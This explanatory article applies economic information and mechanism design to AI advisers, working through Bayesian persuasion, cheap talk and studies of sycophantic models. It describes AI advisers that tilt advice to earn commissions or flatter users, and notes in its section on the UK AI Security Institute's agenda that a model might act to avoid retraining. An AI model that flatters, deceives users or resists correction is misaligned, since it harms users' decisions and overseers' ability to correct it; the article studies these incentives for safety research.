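# Information design and mechanism design for AI advisers

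## A user, an adviser and a designer: the basic model

Information design and mechanism design are branches of economic theory about people who know different things and want different things. Information design studies what an informed party should reveal to someone making a decision. Mechanism design studies which rules, permissions and rewards lead self-interested parties to the outcome the rule-maker wants. Economists developed these theories for auctions, contracts, bank stress tests and school grades. They now also apply them to AI systems, because people increasingly ask for advice from a language model that has more information than they do and may serve someone else's interests.

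The *user* is the human who makes the decision or on whose behalf an AI system acts. The *adviser* is the AI system that has information and sends the user a message, a forecast or a recommendation. The *designer* sets the rules and can be the developer, a platform, a regulator or sometimes the user.

### One purchase in numbers

Suppose a user is deciding whether to buy a product. The *state* is the unknown fact on which the best decision depends, in this case whether the product suits the user. The *prior* is the probability of a good fit that the user assigns before getting any advice, here 0.3. The adviser sees a *signal*, which is evidence about the state such as reviews, specifications or the user's past purchases, and sends the user a message based on it. The user reads the message and decides whether to buy, and then everyone receives a payoff.

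| | Product suits the user (0.3) | Product does not suit (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| User buys | user +1, adviser +1 | user −1, adviser +1 |
| User declines | user 0, adviser 0 | user 0, adviser 0 |

The adviser in this table earns a commission of 1 on every sale, whether or not the product suits the user. An adviser with the same payoffs as the user would tell the user what it knew.

Without advice, buying gives the user 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average. Declining gives 0, so the user declines. With full information, the user buys only when the product suits, which happens 30% of the time, and gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 on average. Perfect advice is therefore worth 0.3 to this user, and no adviser can provide more. If the user believes the product suits with probability p, buying gives p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. So advice helps this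 user only if it can raise p above one half.

Real advisers see imperfect signals, and Bayes' rule gives the belief that a user should hold after hearing from one. The *posterior*, the probability after the advice, is the share of all cases producing that message in which the product suits:

P(suits | "buy") = 0.3 × P("buy" | suits) / [0.3 × P("buy" | suits) + 0.7 × P("buy" | does not suit)].

Suppose an adviser serves 1,000 such users and recommends buying to 90% of those the product suits and 20% of the rest. It then tells 270 of the 300 users the product suits to buy, along with 140 of the other 700. A user told to buy should therefore put the probability that the product suits them at 270/410, about 0.66, and should buy. For a user told to decline, the probability is 30/590, about 0.05. Following the advice yields (270 − 140)/1,000 = 0.13 per user, less than half of what perfect advice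 would yield.

If a sloppier adviser says "buy" to half of the bad matches, the posterior after "buy" drops to 270/620, or 0.44, and the user does better to decline whatever the message. Following the advice would lower the user's payoff by 0.08 on average. A "buy" message still carries information, since it raises the probability of a good match from 0.3 to 0.44, but the advice has no value to this user because it can never improve the decision.

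In the first case the two posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, average back to the prior: 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05 = 0.3. This holds for every rule that the user understands, so an adviser can make some users more optimistic only by making others less so. Bayesian persuasion is the standard model of an adviser that commits to a disclosure rule. In setting out this model, the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that the averaging requirement is the only limit on the beliefs that an adviser with access to the state can induce.

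### What the designer may change

In an information design problem, the payoffs in the table and the user's available actions are fixed. The designer chooses only how messages depend on the state, such as how often the adviser says "buy" when the product is a bad match. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, treat this as a special case of mechanism design, in which the designer can also control outcomes. A mechanism designer could, for example, deduct 1.5 from the commission-earning adviser's reward for every unsuitable sale. Persuading a user to make a bad purchase would then give the adviser 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 instead of +1, so it would do better by being honest. This deduction requires someone to find out after the sale whether the product suited the user.

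A developer can also train a model with better aims. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) write an AI agent's payoff as the agent's own payoff from its actions, which the designer does not know, plus a reward that the designer attaches to actions. Mechanism design sets the reward and takes the agent's own payoff as given, whereas training for better aims tries to replace that payoff. The two approaches overlap in practice. Bergemann and colleagues use the attached reward to represent both permissions in deployment and the rewards developers use in post-training (the stage that shapes a model after it has learned to predict text), and post-training rewards may well alter what a model pursues later.

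### Commitment, obedience and honesty

*Commitment* means fixing the rule from information to messages in advance, so that others can rely on it. In Bergemann and Morris's timing, the designer picks the rule before the state is determined, then the message goes out and the user acts. The designer need not learn the state. A doctor who chooses a diagnostic test, for example, commits to such a rule without knowing what the patient has. In "cheap talk", by contrast, the informed party chooses its words after seeing the state, and no rule binds it. Bergemann and Morris concede that commitment is a doubtful assumption in many settings and defend it as a benchmark. An AI adviser meets the assumption only in part. A deployed model with fixed weights and fixed instructions applies one rule to all its users, but they cannot read that rule, and the model's owner can replace it quickly.

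*Obedience* is the property that following a recommendation is the best response to receiving it. Let the adviser recommend buying with probability x when the product suits and with probability y when it does not. The user does well to obey "buy" if

0.3x − 0.7y ≥ 0.

The careful adviser above passes (0.27 − 0.14 = 0.13) and the sloppy one fails (0.27 − 0.35 = −0.08). There is a matching condition for "decline", but here it holds whenever the first one does, since this user would have declined anyway. With more states and actions the test has the same form. For each recommended action a and each alternative b,

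Σ μ(θ) σ(a | θ) [u(a, θ) − u(b, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states θ, μ(θ) is the prior, σ(a | θ) is the chance that the rule recommends a in state θ, and u is the user's payoff. These conditions are linear in the recommendation probabilities, so a computer can search for the designer's best obedient rule with linear programming.

A rule that fails such a test leaves somebody a *profitable deviation*, a way to gain by departing from the prescribed behaviour. At least four are possible in the purchase example. The adviser can call a bad match a good one. If the user trusts it blindly, recommending the product to everyone raises its expected commission from 0.3 to 1. The user can ignore the advice or misreport their needs and budget. A platform can announce an honest rule, wait until users rely on it and then loosen it. The seller can misdescribe the product or pay for a better recommendation.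 If the seller earns a margin of 1 per sale, it gains an extra 0.7 per trusting user when the adviser switches from honest advice to recommending the product to everyone, so it would pay up to 0.7 per trusting user for that switch.

*Incentive compatibility* is the property that no party gains by misreporting or disobeying. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example of a rule that seems fair but lacks this property. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, a buyer values it at $100 or $20, each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a trade at the midpoint. A seller whose true value is $0 and who reports it honestly gets $10 from a low-value buyer and $50 from a high-value one, or $30 on average. If that seller claims $80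 instead, the low-value buyer no longer trades but the high-value buyer pays $90, so the seller's average rises to $45 by lying.

Myerson's fix changes the terms when one trader is eager and the other reluctant. These pairs now trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager trader a margin of $20. The eager seller then makes $33.33 on average whether honest or lying, so honest reporting can be an equilibrium. The drawback is that the mediator sometimes blocks a trade that both sides would have wanted, with an overall probability of 1/12.

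Honesty and obedience must also be checked together, because a party may lie and then disobey the resulting recommendation. Bergemann and Morris show that these double deviations add no constraint when one user with private information faces two states and two actions, as in the purchase example. They matter once the user has a third option, such as a small trial order.

### The revelation principle

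The designer could choose from endless possible schemes, such as star ratings, questionnaires, bidding or several rounds of chat. The revelation principle, which Myerson stated in a general form in 1982, narrows the search. If rational parties can reach an outcome under some scheme, they can also reach it under one in which everyone reports truthfully to a mediator and then follows its recommendation.

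The proof starts with any scheme and the strategies people use in it, which may include lying and disobeying, and assumes that nobody can gain by changing their own strategy. A mediator can replace this scheme. It asks each person for the truth, works out what they would have said and done under the old scheme, and recommends the resulting actions. Anyone who could gain by deceiving the mediator could also have gained by changing their strategy in the old scheme, which contradicts the assumption.

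In the purchase example, suppose the adviser gives one to five stars and the user buys at four or five. Four stars mean a 60% chance of a good fit, and five stars mean 90%. If the adviser instead says "buy" in both cases, the user's belief is between 60% and 90%, which is still above one half, so the user still buys. A theorist studying what advice can achieve here therefore needs to consider only two messages, "buy" and "decline".

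The principle has limits, some of them relevant to AI. It assumes a mediator that everyone can trust, which is a problem when the mediator is the AI system whose trustworthiness is in doubt. Bergemann and Morris's version also assumes a single designer, a static setting, information that can be used without effort or expense, and no restriction on what the designer can reveal. With several parties, the same rules can support several patterns of behaviour, good and bad. Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that the principle holds across all environments only if the designer assumes that the parties will settle on the pattern the designer likes best. Freely adjustable payments largely remove the problem in his setting, because they can make truth-telling the only equilibrium.

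Action recommendations run into the same trouble. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows this with a two-person game in which one player has good reason to follow the advice whatever the other does, but neither knows which player that is. If the adviser only tells each player what to do, each wants to match the other, and "both disobey" is as stable as "both obey". If it also tells them their roles, only "both obey" is stable. Instructions alone can therefore be worse than instructions with some explanation, although this coordination problem doesn't arise with a single user.

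### What it means for an AI to have preferences

This setup gives the adviser a payoff, and Bergemann and colleagues offer three interpretations of what that could mean for a neural network. On the literal one, developers reward some behaviour in training, and a model's preferences are whatever that process reinforced. A more modest one follows the economic tradition of revealed preference. If a system's choices are stable and consistent, an observer can describe them as if the system were maximising some quantity, and "preference" is shorthand for that description. The third is normative and treats consistent preferences as a benchmark that strong systems competing in markets should come to approach.

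Present models may be too erratic to describe in this way. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested eight models on trade-offs involving matters such as shutdown, deletion and loss of computing power. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, only 5 showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) reports that small changes of context can also alter the preference a model expresses.

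Newer evidence gives the economists more support. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tests twenty models from ten providers and has them carry out the tasks they choose, so that their choices have consequences. More capable models had stronger preferences and less often made circular choices (A over B, B over C, then C over A). But a model can choose consistently on substance and still react to features that should not matter, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds a clear gap between the two.

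These results conflict less than they seem to. A model with no settled attitude to its own deletion may still favour a sponsored product very consistently, and consistency in that decision is enough for the purchase example. Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt and suggest reading their results as conditional on it. They also point out that repeated selection in training can produce strategic-looking behaviour in a system that understands nothing about its situation.

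Incoherence does more harm when an AI has to stand in for the user. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models what a described person would pay for various items. If the answers are $50 for one item and $30 for another, a $20 payment should make the person indifferent to swapping the first for the second. The models' answers broke this kind of rule, and no single utility function could accurately represent them. An agent that works from such answers can't reliably fill in the user's row in the payoff table.

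### Why economists and a government institute took this up

Economists are used to shaping the behaviour of agents whose inner workings they do not understand. Bergemann and colleagues compare the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without knowing how a bidder's brain produces a bid. They see this approach as complementing research on the internals of models. A grant from the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, supports their work. The project is a fund of over £15 million backed by governments, industry and philanthropy, according to its forum post inviting applications, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*.

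AISI's research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, starts from the sycophantic and deceptive behaviour that current models already show, which it treats as arguably evidence that they act strategically. AISI wants safety methods that still work as models become more capable, and it hopes that reasoning about incentives will apply to those models even if extrapolation from past behaviour may not.

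It also lists places where the existing theory does not fit. One classic result recommends paying an agent a fixed share of what it produces when the designer does not know everything the agent can do, but the result assumes that no available action could do the designer severe harm. That assumption is hard to accept for an AI agent. Most economics also treats the sender's aims as fixed, while a developer can retrain a model in response to what it did, and a model that is aware of this may act to avoid the change. AISI's open problems include whether rules, such as limits on the form of the message, could still draw more information out of an AI system when the user knows it is trying to deceive.

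## Advice from an adviser with a known bias

The commission-earning adviser in the purchase example gains 1 from every sale, and the user knows this. (An adviser whose bias is uncertain is a harder case.) How much useful information the user still gets depends on whether the adviser has committed to a disclosure rule. With a binding rule, the adviser can get a rational user who knows about its bias to buy twice as often as honest advice would. Without one, it can't persuade that user of anything.

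### A committed adviser on commission

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out what an adviser does when it can commit. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both start with a 0.3 probability of guilt. The prosecutor chooses the forensic tests and the witnesses, but must by law report everything the investigation finds. The same numbers apply to the purchase example, with the platform as the prosecutor and the user as the judge.

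The platform's best rule is to say "buy" for every good match and for 3/7 of the bad ones, about 43%. Among 1,000 users, all 300 good matches hear "buy", and so do 300 of the 700 bad ones. The posterior after "buy" is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

At that belief, buying has an average payoff of 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, the same as declining, so following the recommendation is a best response. This rule leads to 600 sales, compared with 300 under honest advice. The user buys 60% of the time despite knowing that the product suits only 30% of people and that the platform chose its rule to maximise sales.

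The tie at 0.5 isn't essential. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. A platform that doesn't want to rely on this assumption could recommend 42% of the bad matches, which would raise the posterior to 0.505, and the platform would lose about six sales in a thousand.

The rule follows from the obedience constraint. With x and y as the chances of hearing "buy" for a good and a bad match, the platform maximises its sales, 0.3x + 0.7y, subject to

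0.3x − 0.7y ≥ 0.

Raising x increases sales and loosens the constraint, so the platform sets x = 1. It then raises y until the constraint binds, at y = 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. For any prior p below one half, the same steps give y = p/(1 − p) and total sales of 2p, twice the sales from honest advice.

The 300 good purchases and the 300 bad ones cancel out, so the user's average payoff is 0, the same as with no adviser. This adviser sees the state perfectly and the user always follows it, yet it is worth less to the user than the careful but error-prone adviser described earlier, which was worth 0.13. Obedient advice therefore need not be beneficial, and a high rate of followed recommendations is poor evidence that an AI adviser is helping, even if its users are rational.

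Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this rule hold generally. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that it is right. When the receiver is less than certain, they are effectively indifferent between two actions. In the purchase example, "decline" is always correct and "buy" is correct half the time. An auditor who looked only for good products that the adviser had failed to recommend would therefore find none.

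In this example, giving the adviser some concern for the user has no effect until that concern outweighs the commission. Suppose the adviser values a sale at its commission of 1, plus k times the user's payoff, so that a good match is worth 1 + k to it and a bad one 1 − k. For any k below 1, it still gains from bad matches, so its best rule is still to recommend 3/7 of them, and the user still gets nothing. Above 1, it stops recommending bad matches and the user gets the full 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that in other settings, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can even reduce how much the sender communicates.

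### The concave envelope

We can find the best rule by plotting the platform's expected commission against the user's belief that the product suits them. The graph is a step function, equal to 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. With no message, the belief stays at the prior of 0.3 and the platform earns 0.

If a disclosure rule produces two posteriors, which must average to the prior of 0.3, the platform's average payoff lies on the straight line between the two corresponding points of the graph. The highest average payoff it can achieve is the height at the prior of the *concave envelope*, the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5 and is flat afterwards. At 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the platform's share of sales. The ends of the sloping line give the optimal posteriors,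 0 and 0.5, and the averaging requirement gives their weights, 0.4 and 0.6.

The analyst can also use the shape of the graph to predict how much the adviser will disclose. An adviser does best to reveal nothing if its payoff is concave in the user's belief, and everything if its payoff is convex. The user earns 0 when their belief p is at most 0.5 and 2p − 1 when it is higher, so an adviser that shares the user's payoffs has a convex payoff. The step function is neither concave nor convex, which is why the adviser with that payoff discloses only partially.

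### Everything an adviser could bring about

Bergemann and Morris call any rule that satisfies the obedience constraints a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. In the purchase example, these rules form a triangle whose corners are "never recommend" (x = 0, y = 0), honest advice (x = 1, y = 0) and the sales-maximising rule (x = 1, y = 3/7). The adviser's motives determine which point in the triangle it picks, but they don't change the triangle itself.

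An outsider who knows the payoffs and the prior can use this result without knowing what users were told. No information can make more than 60% of rational users buy. If a regulator saw 75% of users buying, either some users were giving the advice more weight than it deserved or the payoff table was wrong. Bergemann and Morris emphasize this use of the theory, as a bound on what could happen under any information, more than its literal interpretation, in which a designer sends messages.

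A user's own information limits what the adviser can do. Suppose each user also reads an independent review that is right 80% of the time, and the platform can see the result. The review favours the product for 240 of the 300 good matches and 140 of the 700 bad ones. Those 380 users put the probability of a good match at 0.63 and buy without encouragement. The remaining 620 include 60 good matches, and the platform can persuade those 60 users and 60 of the bad matches to buy. Sales fall from 600 to 500, and the average user's payoff rises to 0.10, entirely because of the review.

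The review has to be accurate enough to change the user's decision on its own. If its accuracy is below 70%, a user with only the review would decline after either verdict, and the platform still makes its 600 sales. Bergemann and Morris find the same threshold effect in an example where a firm decides whether to invest. If the firm has a private signal that is right 60% of the time, the set of possible outcomes is the same as with no signal.

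When an adviser has several users, the effect of its advice also depends on which users see which messages. Bergemann and Morris consider two firms and a government that wants both to invest. The good and bad states are equally likely, and investing pays 0.55 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. If neither firm's payoff depends on what the other does, the government can get each to invest 55% of the time when the state is bad. If each firm earns an extra 0.05 when both invest, the government does best with one public message, and the figure rises to 63%. If each loses 0.05 instead, the government does best with private messages that never lead both firms to invest in the bad state, and the figure drops to 50%. An AI system that advises many people one at a time can easily send private messages, which would suit a platform selling something that loses value when many people have it.

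### What the user can count on

A user who knows the rule can't end up worse off than with no advice, because they can always ignore the messages. This is the only general guarantee, and the commission-earning platform leaves the user no better off than with no advice.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied how far above the floor a user could be when a single misaligned AI picks the rule that suits it best. In their model there are n yes-or-no facts, which could be whether each of n products suits the user. The user wants to guess as many as possible correctly, and the AI wants as many guesses of "yes" as possible. The main results are ceilings, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. If the user would get R correct with no advice, this AI's advice can raise that number to at most (n + R)/2, and never above 1.5R. For ten products and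 a user who would get seven right unaided, the ceiling is 8.5.

The proof uses a strategy available to the AI under any prior. The AI names two complete lists of facts, the true one and a decoy drawn at random from the prior, without revealing which is which. Any product that suits the user on at least one list then has at least an even chance of suiting them, so the user buys it. This guarantees the AI many sales, and the more "yes" guesses it gets, the fewer correct guesses the user can get.

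When the products are independent of one another, the user gains nothing from having several, because the AI can apply a separate version of the 3/7 rule to each. Links between products can help the user, because a message that makes one product look good may reveal that another is bad. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-product case in which the user gets 3.9 decisions right instead of 3.1. One of the four messages in that case reveals with certainty that two products suit the user and two do not. The improvement is a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26, so the largest possible improvement is between that and 1.5.

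This gain is fragile, though. In the six-product case, five of the products start at exactly even odds and the model resolves ties in the AI's favour, so the AI would get the same five "yes" guesses by staying silent. The user gets the extra 0.8 only if the AI happens to choose the more helpful of the rules that are equally good for it. Yachbes and Tardos assume this choice by defining their measure as the best outcome for the user among all the rules that are optimal for the AI.

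The floor depends on the user knowing the rule. Kamenica's (2019) review of the field describes the standard decision-maker in this theory as someone who understands how the information is generated and reacts to it rationally. If the platform says "buy" to everybody, a user who thinks "buy" means a certain match buys every time and loses 0.4 on average.

### When nothing binds the adviser

Without the binding rule, the adviser sees whether the product suits the user and then chooses what to say. If "buy" persuaded users, the adviser would say it to all 1,000 of them. Users can work this out, so the word carries no information, their belief that the product suits them stays at 0.3, and nobody buys.

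| Adviser and user | Share who buy | True chance of a good match after "buy" | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Commission, committed to the 3/7 rule | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Commission, no commitment, wary user | 0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Commission, no commitment, trusting user | 100% | 0.3 | −0.4 |

When the user is wary, then, commitment is worth 0.6 per user to the platform and nothing to the user. A platform whose customers distrust it has its own reason to submit to audits, published rules and anything else that makes its promises believable, while one whose customers trust it blindly has a reason to avoid them.

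Talk can still convey some information when the conflict is milder. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses an informed sender who is free to say anything and a receiver whose action affects both of them. In the textbook case, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user wants an action equal to the state, while the adviser wants the state plus a fixed bias b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action and its own ideal. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* gives the example of a financial adviser who always wants the client to invest more than is best for the client.

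Suppose the adviser's bias is b = 0.1. If the user took the adviser's number at face value, the adviser would add 0.1 to it. Once the user learned to subtract 0.1, the adviser would add 0.2, and so on, so precise honesty can't last. Vague messages can remain credible, because they don't let the adviser exaggerate by a small amount.

Suppose the adviser has only two phrases, "invest a little" for states below some cut c and "invest a lot" for states above it. The user responds to each with the average state in its range, c/2 or (1 + c)/2. At the cut itself the adviser must be indifferent between the two phrases, so its ideal action there, c + b, has to lie halfway between the user's two responses:

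c + b = 1/4 + c/2, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the user invests 0.15 if the adviser says "invest a little" and 0.65 if it says "invest a lot". An adviser that sees a state of 0.2 would like the user to invest 0.3. It tells the truth and says "invest a little", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

A range of width w adds w³/12 to the user's expected loss, so with two messages the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031. With no advice the user would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12 ≈ 0.083 on average, so the biased adviser removes just over 60% of the loss. "A little" narrows the state to a range of 0.3 and "a lot" only to a range of 0.7, so an adviser who leans towards more investment is most informative when recommending less.

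As the bias b grows, the cut falls, reaching 0 at b = 1/4. At that bias or any larger one, the adviser's messages carry no information. Smaller biases allow more messages. In general, n messages are possible only if 2n(n − 1)b is below 1, so a third becomes available once b is under 1/12.

Crawford and Sobel prove that, under standard assumptions, the sender in any equilibrium divides the possible states into ranges and reports only which range contains the true state. There is always an equilibrium in which the user ignores the sender entirely. Under some further assumptions, however, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges before the state is known, and the user does better as the two sides' preferences converge. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied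 a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

A user should welcome commitment from an adviser that always wants a bit more than the user does. The adviser's expected loss equals the user's loss plus b², which comes to 0.041 with two messages but would be only 0.01 under complete honesty. The adviser would therefore bind itself to full honesty if it could, and the user would benefit too. The same holds at b = 0.3, where talk without commitment conveys nothing. In the purchase example, where the adviser simply wants the sale, the user can expect to gain nothing from commitment.

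### Which model fits a deployed assistant

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver sees which rule the sender chose, and the sender can't distort or hide the result. A language model with fixed weights partly meets the second condition, because its owner doesn't choose its words in each conversation to suit the state of the world.

Hidden instructions undo much of this. A company that deploys a model usually puts its own instructions before the conversation, where the user can't see them, and can change them for one product, one group of customers or one afternoon. If the company knows which stock it needs to clear and edits the instructions to match, it is choosing its message after seeing the state, as in cheap talk. It can do the same thing more slowly by updating the model without telling users. In both cases the first condition also fails.

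Users could in principle infer the rule from experience, but one person's experience provides little evidence. Suppose a platform announces the 3/7 rule and quietly switches to recommending everything. The share of recommended purchases that are good drops from 50% to 30%. Someone who has made five purchases would see at most one good one 19% of the time under the announced rule and 53% of the time after the switch, so even a result that poor is only weak evidence of a switch. Across 100 pooled purchases, the expected number of good ones is 50 under the announced rule and 30 after the switch, a difference that is hard to miss. Any commitment an AI adviser has is therefore likely to come from someone who collects many users' results, or from published, dated instructions that outsiders can test.

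A third possibility is "verifiable disclosure", in which the informed party can withhold facts but can't lie about them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the older theory into this and cheap talk, and then studies what happens when lying is possible but costly. An assistant that links to sources the user can check partly fits the disclosure model. If it could prove every good match, it would do so for all 300, and a user who got no proof should conclude that the product doesn't suit them. The user would get the full 0.3 even though the adviser wants only sales.

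The right model depends on the product. If an assistant's instructions are public and outsiders test it regularly, its situation is close enough to commitment for the persuasion results to be a fair guide. If an assistant takes confidential instructions from a seller, it is safer to assume cheap talk, and a careful user should give its unsupported recommendations little weight. In both cases, the user can give weight to information they can verify.

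### Flattery

Bias can come from training as well as from a commission. Training an AI system on users' approval creates an incentive to tell people what they want to hear, a behavior that researchers call *sycophancy*. The direction of the bias then varies from user to user.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that knows more than the user about a relevant fact and cares about both accuracy and how well off the user feels. It tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Suppose a policy's true effect is 40 on some scale, and the AI says 50 to a user who hopes the policy works and 30 to one who hopes it fails. Naive users, who underestimate the AI's motive to make them feel better off, believe these numbers and end up 20 points apart on a question of fact. In the model, political preferences influence factual beliefs in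 this way and produce polarisation and radicalisation.

Sophisticated users anticipate the tilt and correct for it, so both arrive back near 40. They still lose information because the AI also makes its messages respond less to the facts, and knowing the direction of the tilt can't restore what the messages leave out. Egorov and Sonin find that greater sophistication may even worsen communication while improving interpretation. This is similar to the example of the financial adviser who adds 0.2 once the client subtracts 0.1.

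Two other results are less expected. Better-informed users get advice that is more informative and less tilted, and the distortion does most harm when a user's hopes and beliefs diverge, as with someone who wants a policy to work but suspects that it doesn't. In this model, the distortion has less effect on people whose hopes and beliefs already agree, who are the usual focus of worries about echo chambers. The model also suggests an audit in which testers vary a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently and work out from the answers how strongly the AI responds to the facts, even when nobody can change the facts.

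An AI adviser's political tilt can have causes other than flattery. Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, reports a working paper by Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki, *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* They gave voter profiles to five major models from three companies and asked which party to support in a Japanese election. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning positions. Hall and Miyazaki trace this to the information AI systems can retrieve, which may shape voting advice as much as training does. A rule change aimed at flattery would not remove that tilt.

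The results of the largest test of how flattery affects decisions are more reassuring than the theory. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each complete ten of thirty tasks, including investing, forecasting the stock market, sharing money with a stranger and updating a belief. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with the same model instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants then made their choice.

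The ordinary model was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and it offered 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between people who had initially leaned opposite ways shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. It shrank significantly in ten tasks and grew significantly in only one. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would widen the gap.

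The more sycophantic version favoured supporting arguments by 59 points instead of 29. It also narrowed the gap less, though it didn't widen it relative to no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the information in the advice generally outweighs the flattery. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, which supports their conclusion. In the theory, a biased message is still useful if it varies enough with the facts.

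They also looked for signs that the market would make models more sycophantic. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average, and that sycophancy showed no clear rise over time. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. People who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others.

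I would not stretch these findings to every kind of advice.

The leanings were only a minute old and concerned tasks most participants had never seen, while people hold political loyalties and personal grudges much more firmly. The model also had no stake in what participants decided. In tasks without a right answer, there is no way to tell whether moving towards the middle was an improvement. Participants also became more confident in those tasks, but flattery could explain that as easily as information.

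Some of the narrower studies that Conlon and Schwardmann review do find harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people were less willing to repair a personal conflict after talking to an AI instructed to be sycophantic than after talking to one instructed to be the opposite. That comparison can't show whether either group would have done better without AI. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarised political issues, but deliberately sycophantic or contrary models sometimes changed them.

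Users seem to notice flattery without holding it against the adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot or another person, or with no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The chatbots also shared more facts and gave their opinions more often. Yet donations did not differ across the three groups. People can therefore trust an AI adviser highly without being influenced much by it, at least when the decision is about their own values.

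People also don't necessarily seek out an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser to ask about a dilemma. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, shared the participant's reasons but recommended a different decision. An adviser that matched the participant on both got 31%, and one that matched only the decision got 29%. This fits with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra flattery doesn't win users. The result is less comforting when the adviser has a commercial interest, because a skilled salesperson would also try to invoke the user's own values while recommending something else.

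### Human advisers whose clients also ask an AI

Personal AI systems also change the advice that people get from other sources. A client may compare a recommendation from a doctor, a financial adviser or an employer's software with a chatbot's answer, and the professional can ask the same chatbot to find out roughly what that answer will be.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an expert who wants the client's decision to land on a target r. The target may be the truth or whatever the expert's institution prefers. The client starts from a prior estimate μ₀ and consults a personal AI with probability p. The client's decision is a weighted average, with weight 1 on the prior estimate, weight r_E on the expert's recommendation S_E and, if the client has consulted the AI, weight r_P on its recommendation S_P. The expert's best recommendation is

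S_E = r + (r − μ₀)/r_E + Δ(r − S_P),

where

Δ = p r_P (1 + r_E)² / { r_E [ (1 − p)(1 + r_E + r_P)² + p(1 + r_E)² ] }.

The second term corrects the client's starting point. The third pushes against the AI, and Δ measures how hard.

Suppose a client asks an expert what percentage of savings to put into shares. The expert's target is 60, the client also starts at 60, and the AI's recommendation is 40. The client gives the expert weight 1 and the AI weight 2, and consults the AI half the time. Then Δ = 0.4 and the expert recommends 68. Clients who ask only the expert end up at (60 + 68)/2 = 64, and those who also ask the AI end up at (60 + 68 + 80)/4 = 52. If the expert had recommended 60, the two groups would have ended up at 60 and 50. Exaggerating cuts the expert's expected squared error from 50 to 40, but clients who ask only the expert get worse advice because other clients also consult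 the AI.

The exaggeration grows with p. If every client consulted the AI, the expert would say 100, and the average of 60, 100 and twice 40 would be exactly 60. The expert's loss is therefore zero both when nobody uses a personal AI and when everybody does. It peaks in between, at p = 2/3 with these numbers, where one recommendation has to serve two very different groups. More trust in the AI always raises the expert's loss but doesn't always raise the exaggeration, because the expert gives up trying to offset the advice of an AI that clients trust overwhelmingly.

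Some experts can't skew their recommendations, for regulatory or ethical reasons. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, they can instead invest in credibility, for example through certification or clearer explanations. Wider use of personal AI can make that investment more or less attractive, depending on how far clients would end up from the target with and without the AI.

All of this is theory, with no data on real experts. It assumes the client treats a recommendation of 100 as an honest but noisy estimate, though anyone who understood the expert's position would discount it. The expert also has to predict the AI's answer, which gets harder as assistants adapt to individual users.

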